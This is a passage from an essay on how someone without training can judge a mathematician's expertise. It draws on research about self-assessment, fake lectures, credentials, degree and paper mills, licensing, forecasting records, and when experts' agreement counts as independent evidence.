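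Kruger and Dunning tried to test that claim by changing people's competence. They gave 140 students ten logic problems, then trained half the students for about ten minutes in solving such problems while the other half did an unrelated task. All the students then reviewed their earlier answers. The training helped weak students recognise how limited their abilities had been. It should have made no difference if low scorers overrated themselves only because their scores were low, since the scores were fixed. Ehrlinger (2008) also points to several experiments in which poor performers were worse at telling which of their own answers were right, a measure that doesn't depend on guessing a rank.

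Later research has had mixed results. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results, using methods designed to avoid the artefact, and found that little of the effect remained. In *A rational model of the Dunning-Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (2021), Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with several thousand people and found the familiar pattern. Their results best fitted a model in which low scorers are worse at judging whether an answer is correct.

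The hirer doesn't have to wait for this dispute to end. The criticism about self-rankings doesn't apply to the grading experiment, which compared the marks students gave with real scores, though the experiment was small and the difference between the groups was only moderately significant. Both sides' figures also suggest that asking applicants how good they are is nearly pointless. In the logic study, the worst group would have answered "62nd percentile" and the best group "68th".

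### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment that tested the effect of a speaker's manner when the talk had almost no content. They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, called him Dr Myron L. Fox, and gave him an impressive but fictitious biography as an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about, and then held a half-hour discussion. According to Armstrong (1980), the talk consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes.

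Three audiences, 55 people in total, heard the actor's lecture. They included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. In questionnaires, they described it as clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense. Knight adds in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that the experimenters had also contrived the discussion period, so even questions from the audience didn't expose him.

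These people were educated but, much like the hirer, were laypeople in the subject, here game theory. The experiment is strong evidence that a performer can fool such an audience. It doesn't give a likelihood ratio, because no real game theorist gave a comparable lecture. The audience might have preferred Dr Fox to a dull but competent game theorist, as the assembly in the *Gorgias* prefers the orator, or might have noticed a difference. The false biography also makes it hard to know how much of the effect came from his manner, and nobody had warned the audience to look for an impostor.

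Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students, who again rated the lecture highly. They tested whether the ratings were high because people tend to agree with statements on a questionnaire, because the students didn't know the subject, or because the speaker was supposed to be a world authority. The effect appeared in every sample. The students enjoyed the lecture, but when asked directly whether they had learned anything, they did not think they had.

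This suggests that after an interview, the hirer would do better to ask "What do I now understand that I didn't before?" than "Was that impressive?" An actor may impress the hirer as much as a mathematician does, but the two might differ in how much they help the hirer understand. The question helps only modestly, because people can feel they have understood something false, and a good mathematician may be a bad teacher.

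A lecturer's manner can also help students learn. Discover quotes the abstract of a follow-up experiment in which 207 students watched lectures that varied in both charm and content, then took a 26-question test. The students learned more when the lecture had more content and when the lecturer was charming. But charm also stopped them from noticing how much the lecturer was telling them, since their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the lecturer was dull.

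### A meaningless equation

Mathematics can also impress people on paper. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and paid them 50 cents each to read two real abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. To one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson had added a statement that the researchers had developed a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither study concerned sequential effects, and nothing in the abstracts corresponded to the symbols in the equation.

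On average, the participants gave the abstract with the equation 4.7 points more than the other one. The difference depended on what they had studied:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

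The figures for mathematics and medicine are too close to zero to count as an effect, although 16 medical graduates are too few to support a firm conclusion about medicine. Experience of reading research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

The participants with scientific training were not deceived, which fits the weak claim that people need some knowledge of a subject to judge work in it by its content. But Eriksson cautions that he did not test whether mathematical training made the difference, and the groups could have differed in some other way. He mentions a similar experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

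The effect is also modest. The average shift was 4.7 points, but the difference between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points, so the shift would often make no difference to which paper someone preferred. It may also be reasonable for a reader who can't check an equation to count it slightly in a paper's favour, if researchers who use equations tend to be more careful. But anyone can copy an equation out of another paper, so this rule stops working once authors know that readers follow it.

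### Someone who can talk like a physicist

The actor and the equation fooled people who didn't know the subject, but the sociologist Harry Collins tried to pass as an expert among people who did. He had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. He attended their meetings and talked to them constantly, but he couldn't do their mathematics or build a detector. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven written questions about the field for Collins and another physicist. Nine researchers in the field then compared both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

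Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call what he had *interactional expertise*: mastery of a field's language without the ability to do its work. They call the ability to do the work *contributory expertise*. People seem to acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among experts. In related tests, colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, were good at passing as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who have heard much less talk about it, usually failed to pass as having it.

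If nine specialists couldn't identify the sociologist, a layperson reading the same answers would have no chance. Unlike Dr Fox, however, Collins gave answers that made sense, and he had learned a great deal of physics to write them. Someone who only wanted accurate answers to those seven questions could reasonably have consulted him, but hiring him as a physicist would have been a serious mistake. The test also involved one very unusual candidate and a few questions that he could answer in words. Asking him to calculate the sensitivity of a new detector would presumably have exposed him.

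The result mainly shows that a good interview may separate applicants who know a field from those who know only its vocabulary, but it won't identify which applicants can do mathematics as well as talk about it.

### What makes a cue costly to fake?

A cue stays useful if incompetent people find it much harder to show than competent people do. A good suit doesn't help distinguish a bluffer from a mathematician, because it costs both the same. Either can act confident without effort, and AI systems can now write fluent technical prose for both. A cue that is hard to fake at first may also become easier to fake once employers start to reward it, because applicants will pay for coaching.

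An applicant's willingness to state in advance what would prove them wrong can be a useful cue, because bluffers can lose more than they gain by faking it. Suppose a bold, specific claim improves any applicant's prospects by an amount worth £20,000 to them, while a public refutation would cost them £100,000. A competent applicant whose claim has a 5% chance of being refuted expects to lose £5,000 from refutation, so they come out ahead. A bluffer who knows the chance is 60% expects to lose £60,000 and would do better to stay vague.

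A sincere crank also thinks the risk is small, so the threat of refutation won't deter him. The claim can still help identify cranks if somebody checks it. At the same invented rates, 95% of competent applicants' claims would survive, compared with 40% of the others', a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. None of this works if the applicant says only that he would change his mind "if the evidence changed", or if the hirer can't find out whether the refuting event has happened. In pure mathematics, that event will often be a counterexample that only mathematicians could recognise.

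The hirer could also try Dr Fox's trick on the applicants by copying five names of theorems from the index of an advanced textbook, inventing five more that sound similar, and asking each applicant which ones are real. The hirer needs no mathematics to mark the answers. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If the hirer invents new names each time, applicants can prepare only by learning what is in the field, which takes a lot of work for someone who doesn't already know it. The test might reject a good mathematician from a different specialism, so the hirer would have to choose a textbook that suits the post.

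Even a perfect score would show only that an applicant knows the field's language. Someone who had learned to talk about mathematics without being able to do it, as Harry Collins did with gravitational-wave physics, would get all ten right. To find out whether the applicant can also do mathematics, the hirer would need a piece of the applicant's work and someone competent to vouch for it.

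## What do credentials show, and who checks the certifiers?

When a mathematics department hires a professor, the person who gives final approval may know no mathematics. Members of the department read the papers closest to their own field. Outside mathematicians write letters about the candidates, and for a senior post the department chooses some of the letter-writers itself. A committee compares the candidates and recommends one. Then a dean, perhaps a historian or a chemist, approves the choice or sends it back.

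Even the mathematicians can't judge most of the applications. In her blog post *How math departments hire faculty* (mathbabe, 2012), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes a department as a set of clusters, such as number theorists and topologists. Each cluster picks its favourites from the applications it understands, then has to persuade colleagues who can't follow the work. O'Neil suspects that these arguments depend more on who supervised a candidate, and at which university, than on the mathematics. She also suspects that a brilliant applicant's file may go unread if nobody in the department knows the field. She says someone should test both guesses with data.

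So a number theorist is a layperson when topologists recommend hiring a topologist. One reader of the post replied that a recommendation is more believable when the candidate works at the edge of the recommender's field, because the recommender then has less to gain. Colleagues can use this cue without reading the candidate's work.

A sensible dean judges the certifiers rather than the candidate's mathematics. The dean asks whether the letter-writers are friends of the candidate, whether they hold posts at good universities, and how the department's earlier appointments turned out. The person hiring alone could ask the same questions, but would first need a reason to think that at least some certifiers know what they are talking about.

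### The regress

There is an argument that the hirer can never find such a reason:

1. A credential gives the hirer a reason to trust an applicant only if the hirer has a reason to trust the certifier.
2. The hirer can't get this reason by checking the certifier's judgements, because they are judgements about mathematics.
3. If another certifier vouches for the certifier, the hirer needs a reason to trust that one too, and so on.
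4. A chain of certifiers that never ends, or that loops back to where it started, doesn't supply a reason.
5. Therefore the hirer has no reason to trust any certifier, unless the chain ends in something the hirer can check.

The last step leaves room for an *exoteric anchor*, a fact that a layperson can check and that makes it likely that a certifier is competent. Judges who decide which experts may testify also need such anchors, as does anyone who relies on an auditor's report about an AI company.

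In practice, chains of certifiers tend to be short. In the United States, a university awards a doctorate, an accrediting agency vouches for the university, and the federal Department of Education recognises the agency. The department's officials are not experts in mathematics. Their recognition is good evidence that a university exists and teaches its students, but weak evidence that its mathematicians are competent.

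### Why agreement among insiders is not enough

When a chain of certifiers loops, the members of a community certify one another. Goldman explains how this can go wrong, assuming that certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods the certifiers think fundamental and who believe what the certifiers take to be the basic facts. A credential therefore shows that its holder agrees with the certifiers. The holder probably knows something if the certifiers are right about their subject, but otherwise has learned their mistakes.

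Astrologers can certify other astrologers. The Faculty of Astrological Studies in London has taught astrology since 1948 and awards a diploma to students who pass its examinations. The examiners may be strict, and the diploma is probably excellent evidence that its holder knows what astrologers believe, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are true.

In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published a test in *Nature* of 28 astrologers whom other astrologers respected. For each stranger's birth chart, they were given three personality profiles and had to pick the one that belonged to the chart's owner. They had expected to be right at least half the time, but they were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Counting the correct answers required no knowledge of astrology, though defenders of astrology have disputed Carlson's analysis.

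The problem extends beyond astrologers. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's book *House of Cards* (1994), which casts serious doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals, even though their profession values credentials highly.

Mathematicians also certify mathematicians, and have examinations, journals and respected elders. A layperson who looked only at how the two communities are organised could not tell which had knowledge to pass on.

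### What could stop the regress

One possible basis for trusting credentials is past success that laypeople can verify. Goldman argues that such success is evidence of expertise in more people than those who achieved it. If some experts have proved themselves, the people they train or recommend probably have similar knowledge, so a few confirmed experts could make many credentials believable. Goldman adds that some experts train people better than others, or set stricter standards for those they certify, so information about the training matters too. The evidence is also weaker for fields further from the one where the success occurred. For example, banks successfully use number theory to encrypt payments, but this is not much evidence about the expertise of topologists.

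Competition between certifiers might also make credentials more trustworthy. A university that would benefit from exposing a rival's bad graduates has some reason to look for them, so its good opinion of the rival's graduates is better evidence than the rival's own. Guerrero similarly thinks that a layperson can sometimes compare two experts if one has more credentials, from a wider range of institutions with better records. But rivals can share a mistake. Competing schools of astrology, for example, might expose each other's weakest students without ever discovering that astrology doesn't work.

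The hirer can also test a certifier by submitting fake work. In 2012 the mathematician Nate Eldredge wrote Mathgen, a program that randomly combines mathematical phrases and symbols into the form of a research paper. The journal *Advances in Pure Mathematics* accepted one of these papers, subject to corrections and a $500 fee. Someone who knew no mathematics could have run the same test, because they would know that a randomly generated paper was meaningless.

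The hirer can't sort real applicants into competent and incompetent, but can submit deliberately incompetent work to a certifier and see how often it passes. The likelihood ratio also requires the rate at which competent work passes, which this test doesn't measure, so a journal that rejected every paper would get a perfect score. Random nonsense is also presumably easier to detect than a plausible false proof. The test also requires lying to referees and wasting their time.

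### Why a difficult credential can sort people

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a credential can separate able people from less able ones even if they learn nothing useful while earning it. In his simplest model, a less able worker produces 1 unit of value and a more able worker produces 2, but employers can't tell them apart before hiring. Workers can acquire education, which costs a less able worker 1 per unit in money and effort, but a more able worker only ½.

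Suppose employers pay 2 to everyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by getting more than *y*, or by getting some education but less than *y*, so each worker chooses between *y* and none:

- A less able worker ends up with 2 − *y* after getting the education and 1 without it, and so stays away if *y* is more than 1.
- A more able worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2 after getting it and 1 without it, and so gets it if *y* is less than 2.

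Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If *y* is 1.5, less able workers would end up with 0.5 by getting the education, so they don't, while more able workers get it and end up with 1.25. Employers then find that educated workers produce 2 and the rest produce 1, as they had assumed.

A credential is evidence of ability because it is harder for less able people to get, which isn't true of a good suit. A doctorate in mathematics seems to fit this model, because someone with little talent for the subject would need many more years to earn one and probably wouldn't succeed.

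Separating people this way can be wasteful. If three-quarters of workers are more able, the average worker produces 1.75. If nobody could get an education and employers paid everyone that average, more able workers would get 1.75 instead of 1.25, and less able workers would get 1.75 instead of 1.

Spence's employers also find out after a while how much each worker produces, and can stop paying extra for a credential if its holders disappoint them. An employer who can't judge a mathematician's ten years of research never gets this information, and might go on paying for a worthless credential indefinitely.

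### Credentials for sale

A *degree mill* is a business that sells degrees for little or no study. In Spence's terms, it lets less able people acquire the signal easily. In the invented example of 100 applicants, a doctorate holder had about a 69% chance of being competent. Now suppose degree mills raise the share of the 90 incompetent applicants who have a doctorate from 5% to 30%, while real universities stay the same. There are still 9.9 competent holders, but there are now 27 incompetent ones, so the chance that a holder is competent falls to 9.9 in 36.9, or about 27%. The likelihood ratio falls from 19.8 to 3.3.

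Checking the certificates would undo much of the damage. Of the 27 incompetent holders, 22.5 bought their degrees. If a search of official lists of accredited universities exposes nine out of ten of these buyers, 6.75 incompetent holders remain, and the chance that a holder is competent rises to about 59%. The hirer should make sure the lists are official, because some degree mills have invented accrediting agencies to vouch for them.

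These businesses can be large. In 2018 the BBC reported that Axact, a company in Pakistan, had sold more than 3,000 fake qualifications, including doctorates, to people in Britain in 2013 and 2014. The buyers included nurses and hospital consultants. In 2023 US prosecutors charged 25 people over a scheme in which Florida nursing schools had sold more than 7,600 fake diplomas. The diplomas allowed buyers to sit the national licensing examination for nurses, and about 2,400 buyers passed. The examination, which didn't depend on the schools, therefore stopped most of the buyers from becoming nurses. Those who passed had shown some knowledge, but hadn't done the training with patients that their diplomas described.

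Published papers are also credentials, because a journal's editors and referees vouch for them. *Paper mills* mass-produce fake or worthless papers and sell them to people who need publications. For *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,786 articles that experts suspected of coming from paper mills. The number of these articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific publications. The researchers acknowledge that some of this growth may reflect more effort to find them. The New York Times (2025) reports their estimate that the real number of paper-mill products may be 100 times the number identified.

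A few corrupt or careless certifiers can do a lot of harm. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns of decisions. They made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of those it retracted. Twenty-five of these editors had also written articles that the journal retracted.

The researchers also studied a business called ARDA, which guarantees its customers publication in journals on a list. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a large index of research journals, later dropped a third of the journals it had covered from ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all its journals. Whether an index has dropped a journal is therefore a useful cue that a layperson can look up, but ARDA replaces dropped journals with new ones. A layperson can sometimes spot a bad journal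 without an index. For example, one journal on the list was supposed to be about HIV/AIDS care but had published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

Most of this evidence comes from outside mathematics, and mathematicians worry more about citations. The London Mathematical Society's *IMU issues report on fraudulent publishing in mathematics* explains that mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, which makes their figures easy to manipulate. If a typical good paper in some field of mathematics receives 5 citations, ten friends who each cite a colleague's paper once can triple its total. Ten extra citations would add only 5% to a biology paper with 200.

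In November 2023 Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, left mathematics out of its list of highly cited researchers. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the field is highly divided, with only a few people working on each topic. A working group of two international mathematical organisations has since urged mathematicians to give citation data as little weight as possible when assessing people.

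In *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics*, Schubotz and Solovej (2025) tell evaluators to read the papers they are evaluating. This is good advice for the committee, but it doesn't help a dean who can't judge the mathematics. Schubotz and Solovej also recommend zbMATH Open, an index of mathematical research whose editors can stop covering a journal if its standards fall. A dean could check whether it still covers the journals on a candidate's list. This would help identify bad journals, but it wouldn't show which of two candidates who publish in good journals is better.

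Even genuine certifiers may have the wrong incentives. Guerrero points out that universities need enough students to enrol and graduate, and that professional bodies find it hard to expel their own members. Some raters give an excellent rating to everyone who pays to be included. An expert may also use a real credential in one field to claim expertise in another field that laypeople can't tell apart from the first.

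### The clerk from Madras

Credentials can also lead people to reject someone brilliant. At the example's original rates, the applicants without a doctorate include an average of 85.5 incompetent people and 0.1 competent people, so each has roughly a 1 in 860 chance of being competent. It would be sensible for a hirer with limited time to ignore them all, but doing so would have meant missing Srinivasa Ramanujan.

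Ramanujan was a clerk at the Madras Port Trust. He had no degree because he had neglected every subject except mathematics at college. In January 1913 he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a letter containing pages of theorems and almost no proofs. He had already written to two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, who by most accounts gave him no help. Hardy at first wondered whether the letter was a fraud, but he spent an evening on it with his colleague J. E. Littlewood. He could prove some of the formulas with effort. He decided that the ones he could not prove must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. Hardy replied in February, asking for proofs, and Ramanujan came to Cambridge in 1914.

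Baker and Hobson may not have been especially careless. Well-known mathematicians receive many letters from cranks and can't spend an evening on each. Some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were false, so a reader who stopped at the first mistake might have thrown the letter away.

A layperson could not have judged Ramanujan's letter to Hardy, but could have waited for him to earn credentials. Ramanujan received a Cambridge degree in 1916 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1918, so a dean could then have appointed him without understanding his formulas. He died in 1920, at the age of 32. The credentials let laypeople rely on Hardy's judgement, but only after several years, and only because Hardy had been willing to judge someone who had no credentials.

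### Does licensing raise quality?

A licence is a credential that people must have before they may do a job. Governments have introduced licences at different times in different places, which lets economists compare results with and without them. In 2015 a White House report reviewed 12 studies of whether stricter licensing improved quality, and only two found that it did.

Some of the best evidence in favour of licensing concerns midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, many American states and cities began to require midwives to be licensed. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared changes in maternal deaths in these places with changes elsewhere, and estimated that licensing reduced the maternal death rate by roughly 7%. Counting deaths requires no knowledge of midwifery, so evidence of this kind could give a layperson reason to trust a licence.

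Teaching certificates seem less informative. Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger (2008) compared the progress of New York City pupils whose teachers had different kinds of certification, or none. Pupils' progress differed little on average between these groups of teachers, but varied widely between teachers in the same group. A head teacher who chose by certificate would therefore have done little better than one who ignored it. The contrast with midwives may arise because a minimum standard does most good where some practitioners are dangerous, and New York's uncertified teachers were mostly graduates.

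Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2020) studied an online marketplace for home repairs and similar services. Customers cared about prices and reviews, but hardly at all about whether someone had a licence. Where licensing rules were stricter, prices were higher and customers were no more satisfied. This is weaker evidence against licensing than it looks, because satisfaction is a poor measure of quality in the jobs where laypeople most need somebody else to check the work. For example, a homeowner may give five stars to an electrician who has left a fire hazard inside the wall.

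### How Americans came to rely on medical licences

In the early nineteenth century many American states licensed doctors, but by mid-century most had repealed or weakened these laws, which critics saw as protecting a monopoly. Orthodox doctors still bled and purged their patients, so it was hard to argue that they cured more people than their unlicensed rivals. Commercial medical schools multiplied, and their lecturers, who lived on students' fees, had little reason to fail anyone.

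States began to bring back medical licensing in the 1870s. An Illinois law of 1877 allowed officials to reject diplomas from bad schools, and in 1889 the Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's power to stop an unqualified man from practising. By about 1900 nearly every state had some form of it. But a licence could still depend on a diploma from a school with no proper laboratory, so somebody had to check the schools.

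The Carnegie Foundation gave this job to Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster with no medical training. He visited all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada and published his report in 1910. He asked what education each school required for admission, how many teachers it had and how well they were trained, how much money it had, what its laboratories contained, and whether its students could learn from patients in a hospital. A person with no medical training can check such things as whether a school has microscopes.

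Flexner still needed doctors to tell him what mattered. He took the medical school at Johns Hopkins University as his model, and an inspector from the American Medical Association, which had already graded the schools, joined him on many of his visits. As a layperson, he applied the profession's standards more bluntly than it had been willing to in public.

The number of American medical schools fell from 162 in 1906 to 131 in 1910 and 95 in 1915. The decline began before the report, partly because state requirements had already made bad schools less profitable. It is also hard to say how much of the public's growing trust in doctors came from better certification, because medicine itself had improved in ways patients could see. From the 1890s, for instance, doctors could treat diphtheria with an antitoxin, which saved many children.

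The reform also excluded people who might have become good doctors. Flexner thought only two of the seven medical schools for Black students were worth keeping, and the other five closed. Kendall Campbell and colleagues (2020) estimated that those five could have trained about 35,000 more doctors by 2019, though the figure depends on how much the schools would have grown.

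## Do past successes or a majority of experts settle the matter?

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a layperson's best evidence, but this seems contradictory. To count an expert's successes, a layperson has to know which of the expert's past answers were right, and laypeople are by definition unable to judge answers in the expert's domain.

His solution is that an esoteric claim can become exoteric. For example, if an astronomer forecasts an eclipse over Santa Fe, anyone there can check the forecast when the day arrives. If her forecasts keep coming true, a layperson can conclude that she must have some way of knowing that other people lack, even without finding out what it is.

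The same reasoning applies to repairs. Most people can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but they can watch a mechanic work on it and see whether it runs again. Goldman adds that it should start working sooner than one left alone. This comparison matters especially in medicine, because most colds go away whatever the doctor prescribes.

Many claims can be checked only when it is too late to help, or never. Willaime (2015), in *Le problème du novice et des deux experts en épistémologie sociale*, imagines a politician, advised by two economists, who must decide whether France should leave the euro. In 2008 one economist forecast five years of growth and the other forecast the financial crisis. If the rest of their forecasts show the same pattern, she should prefer the one who foresaw the crisis. But Willaime points out that this method works only for predictions that somebody can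 verify, and pure mathematicians make very few of those. A non-expert cannot wait for some later event to show that a theorem is true.

Laypeople may also misjudge which successes were difficult. Someone who predicts every evening that it won't rain in Cairo the next day will nearly always be right, while a surgeon who accepts the most dangerous cases may lose more patients than a mediocre colleague. A layperson can correct for this in the forecaster's case by checking how often it rains in Cairo. This is much harder in mathematics, because only mathematicians can say whether a theorem was difficult to prove.

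### Ten right calls in a row

Luck can look like skill when enough people are guessing. Suppose 10 experts and 1,000 guessers each make ten yes-or-no predictions. Each expert is right 80% of the time, and the guessers toss a coin. An expert has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right, so on average 1.07 experts will do it. A guesser's chance is only 1 in 1,024, but with 1,000 of them, on average 0.98 will do it too. Someone with a perfect record therefore has about a 52% chance of being an expert.

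The record is still strong evidence. Ten right calls are about 110 times as likely from an expert as from a guesser, so they raise the chance that a person is an expert from 1% to 52%. The result is disappointing only because experts are so rare in the group. A longer record would help. A hirer who shortlisted everyone with at least 36 of 50 predictions right could expect 9.4 experts and 1.3 guessers, so about 88% of the shortlist would be experts.

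The hirer also needs to see the failures. A swindler can tell half of 1,024 people that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall, then do the same with only those who got the correct tip. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct tips in a row and may well think the sender is a genius.

Luck is less of a worry when a question has many possible answers. Goldman gives the examples of doctors, who choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the Moon. Someone who guesses on three questions, each with ten equally plausible answers, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right, so three successes are about as impressive as ten correct yes-or-no answers.

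### How good are political experts at forecasting?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether political experts have a record worth trusting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He typically asked them how likely something, such as a country's growth rate, was to rise, fall or stay about the same.

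Philip Tetlock summarized his study of political forecasts by saying that the average expert was roughly as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, were more accurate than the experts. Specialists did hardly better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields, and famous experts tended to be more overconfident than obscure ones.

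Tetlock avoided questions that were too easy, so his results don't show that political experts know nothing. They did better than students who had read a short briefing. But the experts had built their reputations without anyone tracking how accurate their forecasts were, and his results suggest that a reputation for political insight is very weak evidence of an ability to forecast.

Later tournaments have scored forecasts from the start. They generally use the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast probability. Someone who gives a 90% chance to each of ten events, nine of which happen, has an average penalty of 0.09. Someone who says 50% every time has an average penalty of 0.25. A layperson can do this arithmetic without knowing any politics.

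From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Each year they picked out the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters. About 70% of these people were in the top group again the following year, compared with about 2% if scores were pure luck. The organisers had put the best forecasters into teams together, which probably helped them stay there, but the gap is too large for luck to explain. A long record on questions whose answers are known within about a year can therefore identify people with real skill.

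A record of accurate predictions may not identify who is right about the more distant future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about the next few years and about the risk of global catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute scored the questions that had come due, it found no clear relation between people's accuracy and how worried they were about catastrophe, so their records couldn't settle the longer-term dispute. An AI system's test scores are also a record of past answers, and success on those tests may not carry over to harder questions.

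### When experts follow the best record

Experts also read each other's records. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang uses a computer model to argue that this can make a community worse at finding the truth, even if everyone's record is complete and public.

The simulated scientists in her model estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. The possible answers run from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, some less skilfully than others. They can all see how well their colleagues have predicted the tosses so far. Each scientist then moves part of the way towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. Some listen only to the top 5%, and the most open-minded listen to the top half.

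Huang compared this with a version in which the scientists still ranked one another but formed their opinions only from their own tosses. Surprisingly, over hundreds of runs, the scientists who listened to the best predictors were less accurate on average, and the link between being accurate and having colleagues' trust was much weaker among them.

Her explanation is that some scientists have good records in the early rounds by luck, and their mistakes spread as others listen to them. Opinions soon become so similar that records no longer show whose is more accurate. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who thinks the chance is 70% and one who thinks it is 72% will predict the tosses about equally well.

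To test this explanation, Huang made the scientists wait until round 51 before listening to anyone, and their accuracy improved greatly once they did. She also had half of them choose their advisers at random. This kept opinions more varied but helped less, because some scientists were listening to poor predictors.

Real scientists exchange data and arguments as well as conclusions, and Huang is cautious about applying the model to them. She also discusses a more optimistic model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists slowly learn whom to consult and the unreliable ones end up consulting the reliable ones. Her own result is less discouraging for a layperson who only watches the experts, since track records were a good guide to which scientists were accurate as long as the scientists didn't copy one another. But a hirer who asks mathematicians whom they most admire might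 get the name of someone who was lucky early on.

### When does a second opinion count?

Copying also reduces what a majority is worth. Suppose that an expert called Xu says a claim is true, and then another called Yates agrees. By Goldman's rule, Yates's agreement is further evidence only if, given what Xu said, Yates would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. In terms of odds:

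odds after both opinions = odds before × likelihood ratio of Xu's opinion × likelihood ratio of Yates's agreement, given Xu's opinion

If Xu is a guru and Yates a devoted follower, Yates will agree whether or not Xu is right. The last ratio is then 1, and Yates's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that the same is true of a less devoted follower. If Yates repeats 80% of what Xu says and is no more likely to repeat true claims than false ones, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is still 1.

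This makes an enormous difference with more experts. Suppose the hirer starts with even odds that a claim is true, and then ten experts all say it is. Each expert working alone would be right 70% of the time.

| How the other nine experts formed their opinions | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Each judged independently | about 4,800 to 1 |
| Each had a 50% chance of copying the first expert and otherwise judged independently | about 26 to 1 |
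| All copied the first expert | 7 to 3 |

If experts are right 70% of the time, each independent expert who endorses a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 7/3. If the later experts instead copy the first one half the time, each would agree with the first expert's endorsement 85% of the time if the claim were true and 65% of the time if it were false, so each agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

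The hirer sees ten signatures in every case and has to find out why each person signed. Goldman says Yates could add to the evidence for Xu's conclusion by reaching it separately, such as through his own experiment, or by going through Xu's reasons and looking for objections Xu had missed. A hirer can ask everyone who vouches for a proof whether they checked it themselves or relied on somebody who had. They may not answer honestly, but the hirer needs no mathematics to understand the answer.

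Experts who have never met can still share a bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference may not be due to bias, since companies may pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Either way, ten favourable reports sponsored by companies are weaker evidence than ten sponsored by non-profits.

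### The argument over counting heads

Goldman accepts that near-unanimity can be good evidence, especially among scientists a layperson can expect to criticise one another. He objects to siding with the majority when opinion is more evenly divided, because the minority may be more reliable or more independent. If each expert is right 70% of the time, three who judge independently outweigh thirty who all follow one leader, by odds of about 5.4 to 1. Goldman's own example is that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, laypeople who knew how each group formed its beliefs shouldn't side with the creationists.

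The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could still go by the number of experts if they presumed that the experts had formed their views independently until they had evidence against it. Goldman replied that this is the wrong presumption, since two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He seems right about mathematics, where specialists in a small field may all have had the same few teachers.

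Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle that people who aren't independent of each other add nothing to each other's opinions. He argues that Goldman's formal argument for this principle depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman accepts that agreement can add weight when people are partly independent, so he and Coady mainly disagree about people who simply follow someone else's opinion.

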